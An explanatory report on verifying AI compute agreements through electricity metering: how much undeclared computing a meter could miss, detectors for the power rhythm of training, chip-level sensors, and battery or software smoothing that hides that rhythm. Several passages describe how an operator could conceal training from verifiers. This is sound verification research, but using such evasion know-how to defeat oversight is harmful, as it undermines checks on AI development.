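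Newer chips do not always raise the ratio. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will have 141,000 H100-equivalents on 351 MW in early 2028, about 400 per megawatt, after Huawei opens a building with its new Ascend 950 chips. This may partly reflect the unit, which measures only peak speed in 8-bit calculations. Two chips with the same rating can perform differently if one has faster memory or a better network.

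The figure for Colossus 2 is the most reliable of the three because its owner disclosed both the number of chips and the power of their servers. For sites without such disclosures, Epoch AI usually infers the chips from what the owner could have bought at the time, and the inference can be badly wrong. In November, Epoch AI revised its list of the chips at Huawei's campus in Wuhu and cut its estimate of the site's computing from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents, while its power estimate fell only from 199 to 197 MW.

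Meta's plans also support the point that the computing a site gets from its power depends on its chips, and they do so without relying on Epoch AI's unit. Ardestani and colleagues calculated that the 150 MW site could have held 108,000 H100s. The 86,000 newer chips in the plan would together do 1.9 times as much training work as those H100s. A state limited by power would have a strong reason to replace its old chips, and one that could not buy the latest chips would be at a growing disadvantage.

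### How much hidden computing could a meter miss?

Even at a declared site with known chips, energy use is only a loose guide to the number of operations the chips performed. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much undeclared computing an operator could add before the site's energy use became too high to explain. They divide the metered energy into three parts:

energy = declared operations × energy per declared operation + hidden operations × energy per hidden operation + overhead

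A meter shows only total consumption, and the energy needed for one operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's settings. On an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, Kimpson and colleagues measured 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. Within one 16-bit format, the range was still 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. Since accurately reported work could fall anywhere in that range, a verifier has to accept a range of energy totals, and hidden work may not push the total outside it.

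Besides a perfect meter, the analysis assumes that the verifier already knows from some other method that the declared work really ran, in the declared number format. The amount of hidden work is then subject to two limits:

energy limit = h × (r_high − r_low) ÷ r_hidden + b

capacity limit = (1 − h) × γ

Here h is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses, and r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest plausible energies per declared operation. The lowest energy per hidden operation is r_hidden, b allows for uncertain overhead, and γ is the speed of the hidden work's number format relative to the declared one. The first limit rises with h, because more declared work makes the expected energy more uncertain. The second falls, because less of the machine is free. The worst case for the verifier is where they meet, at h = 0.42:

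energy limit: 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16

capacity limit: (1 − 0.42) × 2 = 1.16

A result of 1.16 means hidden computing equal to 116% of what the machine could do in the declared format over the same period could have gone undetected by the meter. The result can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a format that runs twice as fast as the declared one.

The 116% figure is a cautious upper bound, since one operator may not achieve all the favorable conditions at once. In an experiment on a real A100, Kimpson and colleagues hid computing equal to 41% of capacity. The worst case for this chip is therefore between 41% and 116%, and even 41% would be a serious gap in an agreement.

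The bound becomes tighter if the verifier knows more or makes stronger assumptions. Each row below includes the conditions in the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Hidden computing that the meter cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| The declared work ran in the declared number format | 116% of capacity |
| How much energy the declared work needs, from repeating it on trusted hardware | 34% |
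| Hidden work resembles the language-model calculations that the researchers measured | 7.1% |
| The chip was warm and in use the whole time | 5.9% |

The drop to 34% depends on knowing the chip's clock speed, which affects the energy per operation. A power meter doesn't show the clock speed, and Kimpson and colleagues say no method for observing it is ready to use. Without knowing the clock speed, repeating the declared work would leave the bound at about 100%. The drop to 7.1% depends on an assumption about what a cheater would want to compute, which a verifier can't check with the meter.

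If 5.9% of the computing at a site with 100,000 H100s were hidden, it would equal the output of 5,900 chips. At the rate used in the draft treaty, these could reach its training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about two days. The measurements also come from single chips. At a whole facility, cooling and power conversion would add uncertainty, and the operator could choose how to spread the declared work over thousands of machines.

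### The rhythm of training

Power readings may be better at showing what kind of computing a site is doing. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together, pause to exchange results and start the next step. Their combined power use rises and falls with each step, about once a second. When a model answers users' questions, requests arrive and finish at different times, so power use usually has no such regular rhythm.

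*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* tests whether a meter at the site's boundary could detect this rhythm. The researchers simulated a data center where one large job used 90% of the computing power and several smaller training jobs shared the rest. The large job was training in half the simulations and inference in the other half. The pauses lowered the training job's power by about 30%, a figure based on published measurements.

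The detector divides five minutes of readings into overlapping frames of 16 seconds. For each frame, it calculates how strongly the power varies at every frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. It then looks for a strong frequency that persists from frame to frame. It penalizes large jumps but allows some shift, because an overheated chip or a slow network link can change the length of a training step.

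The detector found at least 96% of the training runs that operators did not try to hide, with false alarms in 1% of the inference simulations. A simpler test for one fixed frequency found 98% of the runs with a steady rhythm but only 23% when the rhythm drifted moderately. Deliberate concealment lowers the detection rate, but it can also require a lot of extra computing.

The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaging the power over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. An average over a full second covers about one cycle, so the high and low parts largely cancel out. A 15-minute reading covers around 900 cycles and doesn't show them at all. Revenue meters already measure current and voltage fast enough internally, but an agreement would need meters that store or analyze those measurements.

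A test with a 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute period would raise about three false alarms a day at a compliant site. The researchers therefore also developed a test that combines results over a longer period. It raised a false alarm on three of 2,000 simulated days without a large training run.

These results come entirely from simulations. The researchers based the training part on published data, but they created the inference part themselves and have not compared it with measurements from real sites. The false-alarm rate depends on what ordinary inference looks like. A company that processes a large batch of documents overnight might repeat the same calculation at regular intervals, and the power controller on an A100 can produce a cycle of its own. The method also covers only training that runs in synchronized steps at the expected frequencies.

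An alarm would therefore justify asking questions or inspecting the site, but it would not prove a violation. If the agreement allowed small training runs, the verifier would also need other evidence to show how large the detected run was.

### Sensors closer to the chips

Researchers have obtained similar or better results on real hardware by measuring much closer to the chips. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine measurements that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models, with up to eight chips working together. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, using data sampled only once a second. This slower rate was enough because the classifier used several kinds of data and did not need to detect each training step.

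The operator's own software normally reports these readings, so a dishonest operator could falsify them. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this problem by clamping a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. The probe took 10 million readings a second, and each recording lasted five seconds. Their method separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on AI models that were new to it. It worked almost as well when they kept only one reading in 256.

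*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need examples of forbidden work. Inspectors would record the chip's supply current during permitted work, then look for anything that differed from those recordings. In tests on one H200, the method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained prohibited training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

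| Study | Where the sensor is | Readings per second | Evidence | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* | Site's power supply | 2 or more | Simulation | At least 96% of unconcealed training runs found |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Inside the chip | 1 | Nine chip models | 98.2% accuracy |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Chip's power cables | 10 million | One chip | 97% accuracy |
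| Kimpson | Chip's power cables | About 200,000 | One chip | At least 99.9% of prohibited training periods flagged |

These percentages are not directly comparable, because the studies used different tasks and different mixes of work. Putting a probe on every chip would also produce too many false alarms. With 250,000 probes at the 400 MW site described earlier and Kimpson's false-alarm rate, inspectors would get around 28,000 an hour. They would have to monitor only a sample of chips, or require several chips in the same job to trigger an alarm together.

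Kimpson's method also depends on clean recordings of the permitted work. If inspectors forget to record an idle chip, the monitor raises an alarm almost every time the chip is idle, so the inspectors will quickly notice the mistake. But if the recordings contain forbidden training, the monitor may miss later violations without any warning. Inspectors could run a known training job to check that the monitor flags it, but this test would not expose every bad recording.

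### Batteries and smoothing

Grid operators consider the rhythm of training a problem because large, rapid changes in demand can make the grid unstable. *EasyRider* (2026) gives the example of a site whose draw might fall from 35 to 7 MW each time its chips pause to communicate. It proposes server racks with batteries and electrical filters that spread these changes over 30 seconds or more. A meter at the site's boundary would then record little of a one-second rhythm.

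Such smoothing is still under development. *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) describes batteries as promising, but says that controlling them well enough remains an open problem. If batteries become common, a verifier could place a second meter between them and the chips. A meter on the battery itself would also work, because the battery charges and discharges in time with the training steps. An agreement would already need meters on large batteries for the energy balance, and those meters could also detect the training steps if they were fast enough. If the batteries were inside the racks, as in *EasyRider*, the meters would have to be there too.

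Meta uses software to keep its chips' power use high during short pauses in training by having them run unneeded calculations. Ardestani and colleagues report that this eliminated the training pulses from a large cluster's power draw and slowed the training by less than 3%. A second meter would not recover the pulses, because the chips actually use the extra power. A sensitive detector might still find a weak rhythm, but Meta's measurements do not show whether one remains.

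Because of this smoothing, the absence of a regular rhythm in a site's power use gives a verifier only weak evidence that the site is not training. Energy use also becomes a less reliable measure of useful computing, since some of the energy goes into calculations that only keep demand steady. An agreement could require operators to declare any smoothing and to switch it off for short tests where the utility allows it.

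### A monthly total or a fast trace

If the example data center averages 70 MW in October, it uses 52 GWh that month. Its meter, taking two readings a second, would also record about 5.4 million separate values, which would show changes in power that the monthly total does not.

| Question | Monthly energy total | Two readings a second |
|---|---|---|
| Did the site stay within an energy limit? | Yes, it can show this | Yes, after adding up the readings |
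| Did the site exceed a power limit for an hour? | Usually not visible | Visible |
| How many chips were running? | Rough average, if the chip type is known | Rough estimate for any moment, if the chip type is known |
| Was the site training a model? | Not visible | Often visible, unless smoothing removes the rhythm |
| How many operations did the chips perform? | Weak bound | Possibly a somewhat better bound |

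More frequent readings may do little to improve the estimate of total computing. Kimpson and colleagues' analysis allows the energy per operation to change freely from moment to moment, so only the total energy matters. They think a verifier could learn more from a detailed trace by using the practical limits on how quickly a chip's power and clock speed can change, but they have not calculated how much more.

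A rival could learn from a monthly total roughly how busy a site was and whether it was growing. A fast trace could also show how often a large training run failed and when it finished, which would help the rival guess when the next model will be released.

Measurements closer to the chips can reveal even more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that used physical signals to recover the structure of AI models and even their weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Rahman and Tajdari consider their slower readings privacy-protecting because the readings do not include a model's weights, code or training data. A site meter that combines the power of thousands of chips should reveal far less about any one model than a fast probe on a single chip.

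One compromise is to analyze the fast readings at the site. A jointly approved device could reduce each five minutes of data to one score for how closely the power use resembled training. The verifier would receive 288 scores a day and an energy total, while the detailed readings stayed in a sealed store that both sides could open after repeated alarms. The scores would still show roughly when the site was training, but the verifier could hardly check an agreement that restricts training without that information.
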